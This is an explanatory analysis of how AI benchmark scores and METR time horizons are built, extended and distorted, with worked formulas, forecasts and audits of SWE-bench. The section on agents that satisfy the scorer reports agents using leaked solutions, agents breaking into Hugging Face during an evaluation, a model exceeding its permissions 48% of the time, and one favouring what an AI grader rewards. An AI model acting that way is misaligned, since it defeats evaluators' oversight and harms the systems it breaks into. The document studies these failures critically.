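Their argument has changed with the evidence. The abstract for a talk by Narayanan (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, 2026) calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously". In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan goes further and predicts that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that lacks a precise specification, including deciding what to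 do next, because he thinks "unknown unknowns" will make them unwilling to leave it to AI.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply this to programming. They describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, but they think better AI alone won't automate the other two. They also think there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of ability, even in fields with little regulation.

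This objection differs from the one about the bar exam. In 2025 the complaint was that test scores did not show whether AI could do professional tasks. Narayanan now expects AI to do those tasks, and argues that a job is more than its tasks. Benchmarks can hardly test that claim, because somebody has to specify a task before it can go into a benchmark. But Narayanan expects people to keep the rest of the job mostly because they will be unwilling to hand it over to AI. If agents became good at working out what needs doing, a company with cheaper competitors might risk handing it over.

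In his July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that the framework holds unless there is a sharp break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He was not very worried about such a break, and in August he and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, listed two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". METR's October estimate for Anthropic makes a break harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with that claim, since AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose its direction.

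### The best reply: scores rise together

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If each benchmark measured only its own narrow skill, these correlations would be low.

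Factor analysis, which psychologists used to identify *g*, gives a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation, more than *g* usually explains in people. If one ability underlies exam answers, programming and puzzles, bookkeeping probably draws on it too. This is the best argument for treating benchmark trends as evidence about jobs on which nobody has tested the models.

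The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the common ability on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows its formula from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

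Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still go on the same scale, provided other models link their benchmarks. To fix the units, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version uses 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power.

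In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for estimating each model's capability as a single number, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They chose a single number for simplicity and say that it can't fully describe a model's abilities. Even so, their estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). This is a useful check against a separate measure, although METR's tasks are also software tests.

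### Why a common factor may not extend to jobs

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 is worse than a 2025 model at almost everything, so any two tests that include both will tend to agree. Epoch AI acknowledges that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations. Krakauer tried to avoid this by analysing each period separately. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group had only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

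Size has a similar effect, since bigger models tend to do better on everything. Kearns looked at 19 sets of reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them. This fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters in each model, which is still substantial, so size doesn't explain all of the correlation.

The remaining agreement could have either of two causes, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Both cases would produce similar scores but different forecasts, because in the contingent case AI gets good at bookkeeping only if somebody pays to train it on bookkeeping.

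After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which did better than expected as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and the extra skill apparently had not spread to mathematics. Epoch AI's writer considers this slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because training on one industry's work might also improve performance in others.

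The Agent Company, set in a simulated software firm, and OSWorld, which involves operating a desktop computer, had some of the largest weights in this second pattern. Neither was among the benchmarks that carried most of the weight in the general factor. So in this analysis the general factor was weaker on two of the tests most like remote office work. The data go only as far as about GPT-5, the second pattern was barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. The analysis would be well worth repeating with current models.

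The ECI cannot detect a skill that none of its benchmarks tests. If every benchmark gives clear instructions, the scores do not reflect the ability to work without them, and this omission does not worsen the ECI's fit to the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows by recalculating them for single fields such as mathematics.

Even a good common scale would not show how far AI is from doing a job. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a rough test is often good enough for ranking, because someone who scores higher in mathematics is probably better at it. Judging the size of an improvement is harder, because one more point has to mean the same amount of extra ability everywhere on the scale. The gap between 130 and 150 on the ECI is the gap between two particular models, and no score marks the point at which AI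 could replace a company's bookkeeper. METR's time horizon at least uses human working time as its unit, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but it covers only a particular set of software tasks.

Psychologists learned that *g* predicts job performance by comparing test scores with separate information about how well people did their jobs, not by comparing tests with one another. The equivalent for AI is to give models paid work, check whether the results are good enough to use, and see whether models with a higher ECI do better. The recent rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that they will, at least on projects that come with a written brief.

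## How a time-horizon curve is made, read and extended

METR's time horizons are in hours of skilled human work, so it is easy to extend the curve and calculate when it would reach a working week or a working year. How well that date predicts when AI can do that much work depends on how METR chose its tasks, timed the people who did them and turned the results into a curve.

### Choosing the tasks and timing people

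METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task must also be one coherent piece of work that a team couldn't simply divide up. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can be a long task.

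METR has changed the tasks twice. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53. Most of the dropped or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let a model cheat. The changes brought the total to 228 and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This set also soon became too easy for the models. The harder tasks that METR added in November 2026 include open-ended ones that require judgment, on which AI does less well, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

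METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can. METR says they average about five years of experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people typically attempt each task. In the original study, METR paid them extra for speed or success. It counted an attempt as failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review with the same title as METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

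METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, leaving out failed ones. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task's human time is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR could not get valid times this way, for instance because too few people succeeded. It used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian report. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, where METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

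### Turning success rates into a horizon

For each model, METR chooses a scaffold and settings on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Software and staff check the runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

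log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes in minutes, and p is the model's chance of success. The left side, the log-odds of success, is 0 when p is 50% and increases with p. The model's log-odds on a one-minute task are a, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR fits a and b to the model's results, giving less weight to tasks that have many similar tasks in the set.

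A horizon is the value of t at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. At 50%, the left side is 0, so log₂(t) = a / b. At 80%, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (a − 1.39) / b.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, can serve as an example. On the original tasks its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures correspond to a curve with a = 4.01 and b = 0.565, and the calculation goes as follows:

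- 50% horizon: 4.01 / 0.565 = 7.10, and 2^7.10 is about 137 minutes.
- 80% horizon: (4.01 − 1.39) / 0.565 = 4.64, and 2^4.64 is about 25 minutes.

The same curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon sharply. At 99%, the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The success rate that matters depends on the work. A company would probably not keep a bookkeeper who got one task in five wrong, but Lewis points out that an AI able to make scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at any success rate.

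The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the length of time that an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. In their data, 83% of model-task pairs had the same outcome on every run, compared with about 60% if only chance and task length mattered. So a model's failures are fairly predictable once someone has tried it on a particular task, and a user can get much better than 50% reliability by learning which tasks to give it.

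### The results so far

In the table below, the GPT-2 horizon comes from the review of METR's paper, the figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 from METR, the Claude Opus 4.6 horizon from Cotra, and the last row from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
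| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on the new checkable tasks | – |

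The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR calculated 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues gave a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days). This is much shorter than the long-run figure but longer than the 89 days METR had already measured in January.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post on Time Horizon 1.1, had calculated the same rate, up from about threefold annual growth before 2024, and predicted that it would probably not last. It argued that developers had been expanding reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base. Once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total, so the post expected progress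 to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no clear slowdown yet, though the prediction also covers 2027.

The table also gives a reason to be cautious about the November figures. The rise from 12 to 27 hours in about nine months is a little over one doubling, but a pace of 3.6 months per doubling would have produced two and a half. The likely explanation is that the two figures come from different tasks. For growth on the new tasks to match the faster pace, Claude Opus 4.6 would have to score about five hours on them, which is close to the bottom of its confidence interval. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, the rise to 27 hours took about 21 months, or 4.4 months per doubling. The recent pace is clearly fast, but the second digit of "3.6" is not very reliable.

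METR had reason to replace the old tasks, because the best models could already do most of the long ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Extending the curve to a work-year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings needed to get there from 27 hours is

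log₂(2,000 / 27) = 6.2

That takes about 22 months from November 2026 if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 43 months if it doubles every seven. The same calculation works for other targets.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
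| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | summer 2030 |
| Work-year at 80% success | 8.7 | summer 2029 | end of 2031 |

The last row assumes that a model's 50% horizon stays about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, the ratio for GPT-5. This is a reasonable guess because METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

The 2028 date assumes that developers can keep up the recent pace for almost two more years, while the 2030 date assumes that progress now returns to its average from 2019 to 2025. Neither date allows for further acceleration. When METR introduced the method, it compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either, but the comparison ended in March 2025, so it can't rule out acceleration since then.

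Both dates also depend on the assumption that difficulty for AI keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond the range METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks of up to about 30 hours and see no reason to expect longer ones to follow the same pattern. If a month-long task is barely harder for an AI than a week-long one, a small improvement could make the horizon jump from a week to a month. But models could keep improving while the horizon hardly moves if month-long tasks are much harder.

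Even if the extrapolation is right, it predicts only when an agent will have a 50% chance of completing a precisely specified, automatically scored software task that would take a capable newcomer a year. That is a narrower ability than an agent would need to replace an employee.

### How reliable the growth rate is

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Using the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, they replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, whose shape depends on the data. They then divided the tasks into five parts, keeping similar tasks together, and used both versions to predict the results on each part from the other four. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

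The curve is close to straight over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task in the suite that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flat stretch mostly affects estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals for some of these models, but the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

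The flat stretch is a good reason not to read much into the curve's exact shape in 2023 and 2024, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the formula can't have created the trend. The two statisticians also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore shows a real and fairly steady rise in ability on its tasks, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

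METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, even when they come from a few people or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because if METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, all the horizons would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

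An error that varies with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Its times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

The choice of tasks has affected the estimated doubling time more than the choice of statistical method. Moving to Time Horizon 1.1 cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. It had no strict rule for which tasks to include, so another reasonable selection could have given a different figure. Still, METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, on both sets of tasks, all lie between 89 and 165 days, so horizons on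 this kind of software task have been doubling about every three to six months.

### How far off the level could be

The horizon of any one model is much less certain. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when the organisation changed its tasks, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure that had made the 50% horizons of recent models too long. Fixing it shortened them by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. The scaffold also makes some difference. On identical tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's old testing software and 78 minutes with the new one, though this gap is well within the margin of error.

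Part of the problem is the small number of tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, the LessWrong writer shash42 noted that only six of the tasks METR used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet were two to four hours long, and that most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have lengthened its model's horizon considerably by training on such contests. METR has since added tasks, but a horizon close to the length of the longest tasks in any set will depend on relatively few tasks.

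The human times add further uncertainty, though their errors partly offset each other. METR ignores failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler found that counting them lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's contractors start without background knowledge, and an employee who already knows the project could do the same work faster. METR therefore thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would need. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

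People also vary a lot in speed. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the November figure of 27 hours could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

This matters less for forecasts than the choice of pace does. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date for a work-year by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one, while choosing between the two paces moves it by 21 months. The horizon is a rough measure of what a model can do today, perhaps right to within a factor of two or three. For a forecast of 2030, that error matters much less than whether the pace lasts.

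### Applying the curve to other kinds of work

METR warns on its results page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because the human times are for people new to the project, the tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs are much messier than the tests. Jobs tend to involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later judged the same kind of output both with an automatic score and by assessing whether the work was good as a whole, and agents did substantially worse on the overall assessment. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore likely to shrink when a person has to be satisfied with the result.

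Evidence from other fields gives more support to the view that benchmark progress predicts automation. METR estimated horizons in several domains besides software and found similar exponential growth, although the horizons were very different lengths. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field with a shorter horizon but the same doubling time, as with visual computer use, would reach the same level later. If its horizon were ten times shorter, it would be one year behind with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and almost two years behind with a doubling time of seven months. If its horizon were a hundred times shorter, it would reach a horizon of one work-year in 2030 instead of 2028 at the faster pace, and in 2034 instead of 2030 at the slower one.

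The recent pace may not apply outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields that best suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. For most office work, the seven-month doubling time is therefore a safer assumption than 3.6 months, though it also comes from software.

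A more basic problem is that a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is largely true of METR's software tasks. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time predicted AI success poorly, and METR concluded that the measure wasn't sound there. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and the method has also failed on freelance projects. In work like this, a model may fail a ten-minute job and complete a ten-hour one. The fitted curve is then nearly flat, so a tiny change in the results can enormously shift the point where it crosses 50%.

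Comparisons with work inside AI companies also suggest caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work.

METR's curve is good evidence that AI will soon be able to complete very long, precisely specified programming projects, and it gives a rough idea of when. It doesn't show when AI will be able to do similar work in bookkeeping, law or design. To estimate that for bookkeeping, for example, researchers would have to time people on bookkeeping tasks, check that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and run several generations of models on the tasks to see how fast the horizon grows.

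## Checking whether a score overstates or understates ability

A model may score too high because it saw the answers in training, or too low because the testers gave it a poor scaffold. A chart of scores shows neither problem. SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI programming for about 18 months, had some faults that inflated scores and others that lowered them. OpenAI, which created the test, has published a detailed account of these faults.

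### What SWE-bench Verified contains

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a real bug report or change request, along with the project's code from before developers addressed it, and has to write the fix. A program then runs tests that the model can't see, checking that those that failed on the old code now pass and that those that passed before still do.

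Many of these tasks were vague or had faulty tests. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Other testers kept reporting them, and by September the top score was 97.0%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

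### Contamination

Contamination can make a model score higher on tasks published before its training ended than on newer ones, or score lower when someone rewrites a task without making it harder. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), a programming test based on medical specifications, uses a version of the second check in a task that keeps the name of a famous clinical scoring system but changes the rules, so a model that relies on memory gets it wrong.

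The clearest sign that memory has inflated a score is reasoning that contains information the task didn't provide. OpenAI found this when GPT-5.2 worked on a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, and it may have helped on other tasks too.

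OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, with 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID number.

Proof that a model was exposed to a benchmark's tasks doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models recalled the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% elsewhere. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that reviewers had chosen the SWE-bench Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which might also make the right file easier to guess. That paper also checked nine benchmark setups and found that many were open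 to contamination, but it confirmed fewer actual incidents.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

If the answer key or the tests are wrong, strong models from different companies tend to fail the same tasks, and scores stall below 100%. OpenAI therefore audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

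- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

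The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the early 2026 record of 80.9% was close to the limit for a model that neither remembered nor guessed the hidden requirements.

The later score of 97.0% means a model passed 485 tasks and failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. A strong programmer can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the rest of a project's code, but the evidence from GPT-5.2 suggests that memory helped a lot. The rise from 80.9% to 97.0% is therefore poor evidence that AI got better at fixing bugs.

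OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and OpenAI's check found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249. Even if the model that scored 80.3% solved every sound task, about ten points of its score came from broken ones.

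Broken tasks can also raise a score. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks was that their tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Such faults are harder to notice because people rarely investigate a success. Their effect on scores can be large. *TEA-Bench-BR* cites an earlier project that wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, and lowered models' pass rates by up to 28.9%.

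### Agents that satisfy the scorer without doing the task

An agent may get a good score without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution. A sign of this is that the score falls when testers close the loophole. An audit cited in *Beyond Passing Tests* found that agents on SWE-Bench Pro used leaked solutions and hidden information about the evaluation. The agents did "substantially worse" once the auditors removed these.

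OpenAI's agents showed a related tendency in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permissions. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

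The 48% is a good reason to read the transcripts of an agent's runs before trusting its score, though it doesn't show how much any benchmark score was inflated. The problem may not have gone away. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

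### Training aimed at one benchmark

A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble a benchmark's, without using any of the test questions. The resulting score reflects real skill, but only at one kind of puzzle. Faisal reports an extreme case from the 2026 ARC Prize competition. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model that can also write software and draft contracts, had scored 37.6% a year earlier. The two models were tested on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that models with similar scores can differ in how useful they are.

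This kind of training should produce a high score on one test and much lower scores on others that are supposed to measure the same ability. ARC Prize lists the model Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap is suspicious, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires skills that ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles don't, such as exploring and remembering. GPT-5.6 had a similar gap, at 92.5% and 7.78%, partly because of the scaffold.

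### Selective reporting

Companies choose which results to publish. Warning signs include a lack of results for competitors' models, a benchmark that nobody outside the company can inspect, and a comparison between scores from different setups. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives an example of the first two. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for other companies' models on this benchmark and didn't describe how OpenAI had built or checked it.

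Comparing scores from different setups can have a bigger effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra used an adapted scaffold and Sol used the standard one. That comparison suggests an improvement of 92 points. When both models used the standard scaffold, the improvement was 55 points, which is still enormous.

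Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail that includes the results of manual checks, the precautions against leaks, and a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI's two audits do not meet this standard because the company did not publish which tasks it found to be broken.

### Faults that make scores too low

Flawed tasks lower the score of a model that hasn't memorised them, as on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also commonly understate ability because of a weak scaffold, a small budget or poor elicitation (too little effort by the testers to get the model's best performance). ARC-AGI-3 illustrates all three.

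OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on the benchmark's games. The standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out its plan again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

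A company has an interest in finding a setup that suits its own model, but ARC Prize has since run both kinds of scaffold itself, on hidden games, and found even larger differences.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

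The choice of scaffold changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard scaffold and two points lower with the adapted one.

How much a model is allowed to think also affects its score, though the size of the effect depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard scaffold, but at least 96.7% at every effort setting with the adapted one. With the standard scaffold, the low-effort run also cost more, at about $38,000 compared with $26,000 for the maximum-effort run.

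ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as a fair way to compare companies' models, since all of them get the same minimal interface and must decide what to write down. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the adapted score is more relevant to a forecast about remote work, because an employer would use the model with the memory features that its developer provides. Those features are general ones that OpenAI uses in its own products, and they contain no hints about the games, so a 30-point gain from them mostly corrects an underestimate of the model's ability.

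### Comparing a public set with a hidden one

The most useful check for contamination is to give a model new, unpublished tasks of the same difficulty as the public ones. If it has learned the public tasks by heart, it should do worse on the new ones. Suppose it solves a share p₁ of n₁ public tasks and a share p₂ of n₂ hidden ones. The gap and its 95% margin of error are roughly

gap = p₁ − p₂

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

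For example, a model might solve 80% of 500 public tasks and 70% of 100 hidden ones. The gap is 10 points and the margin of error is 9.6, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points. With 500 hidden tasks, the margin would shrink to 5.3 points.

When test sets are small, a higher score on public tasks than on hidden ones may be due to chance rather than contamination. With the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games and 7.8% on its 55 hidden ones. The public score is 70% higher, but the difference is only 5.5 points. If we treat each game as won or lost, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. Games can also earn partial scores, which would make the true margin smaller, but even a margin half that size would exceed the difference.

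The two sets must also be equally hard. When SWE-Bench Pro came out, leading models scored about 23% on it and more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses this contrast to question AI's apparent progress, but concedes that some of the gap reflects SWE-Bench Pro's longer, harder tasks. The same problem affects Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses private code licensed from companies. Its best result was 38.8%, far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks involve different work and there are only ten of them. The margin of error on that score could be as large as 30 points, and running each task several times doesn't reduce it much, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time.

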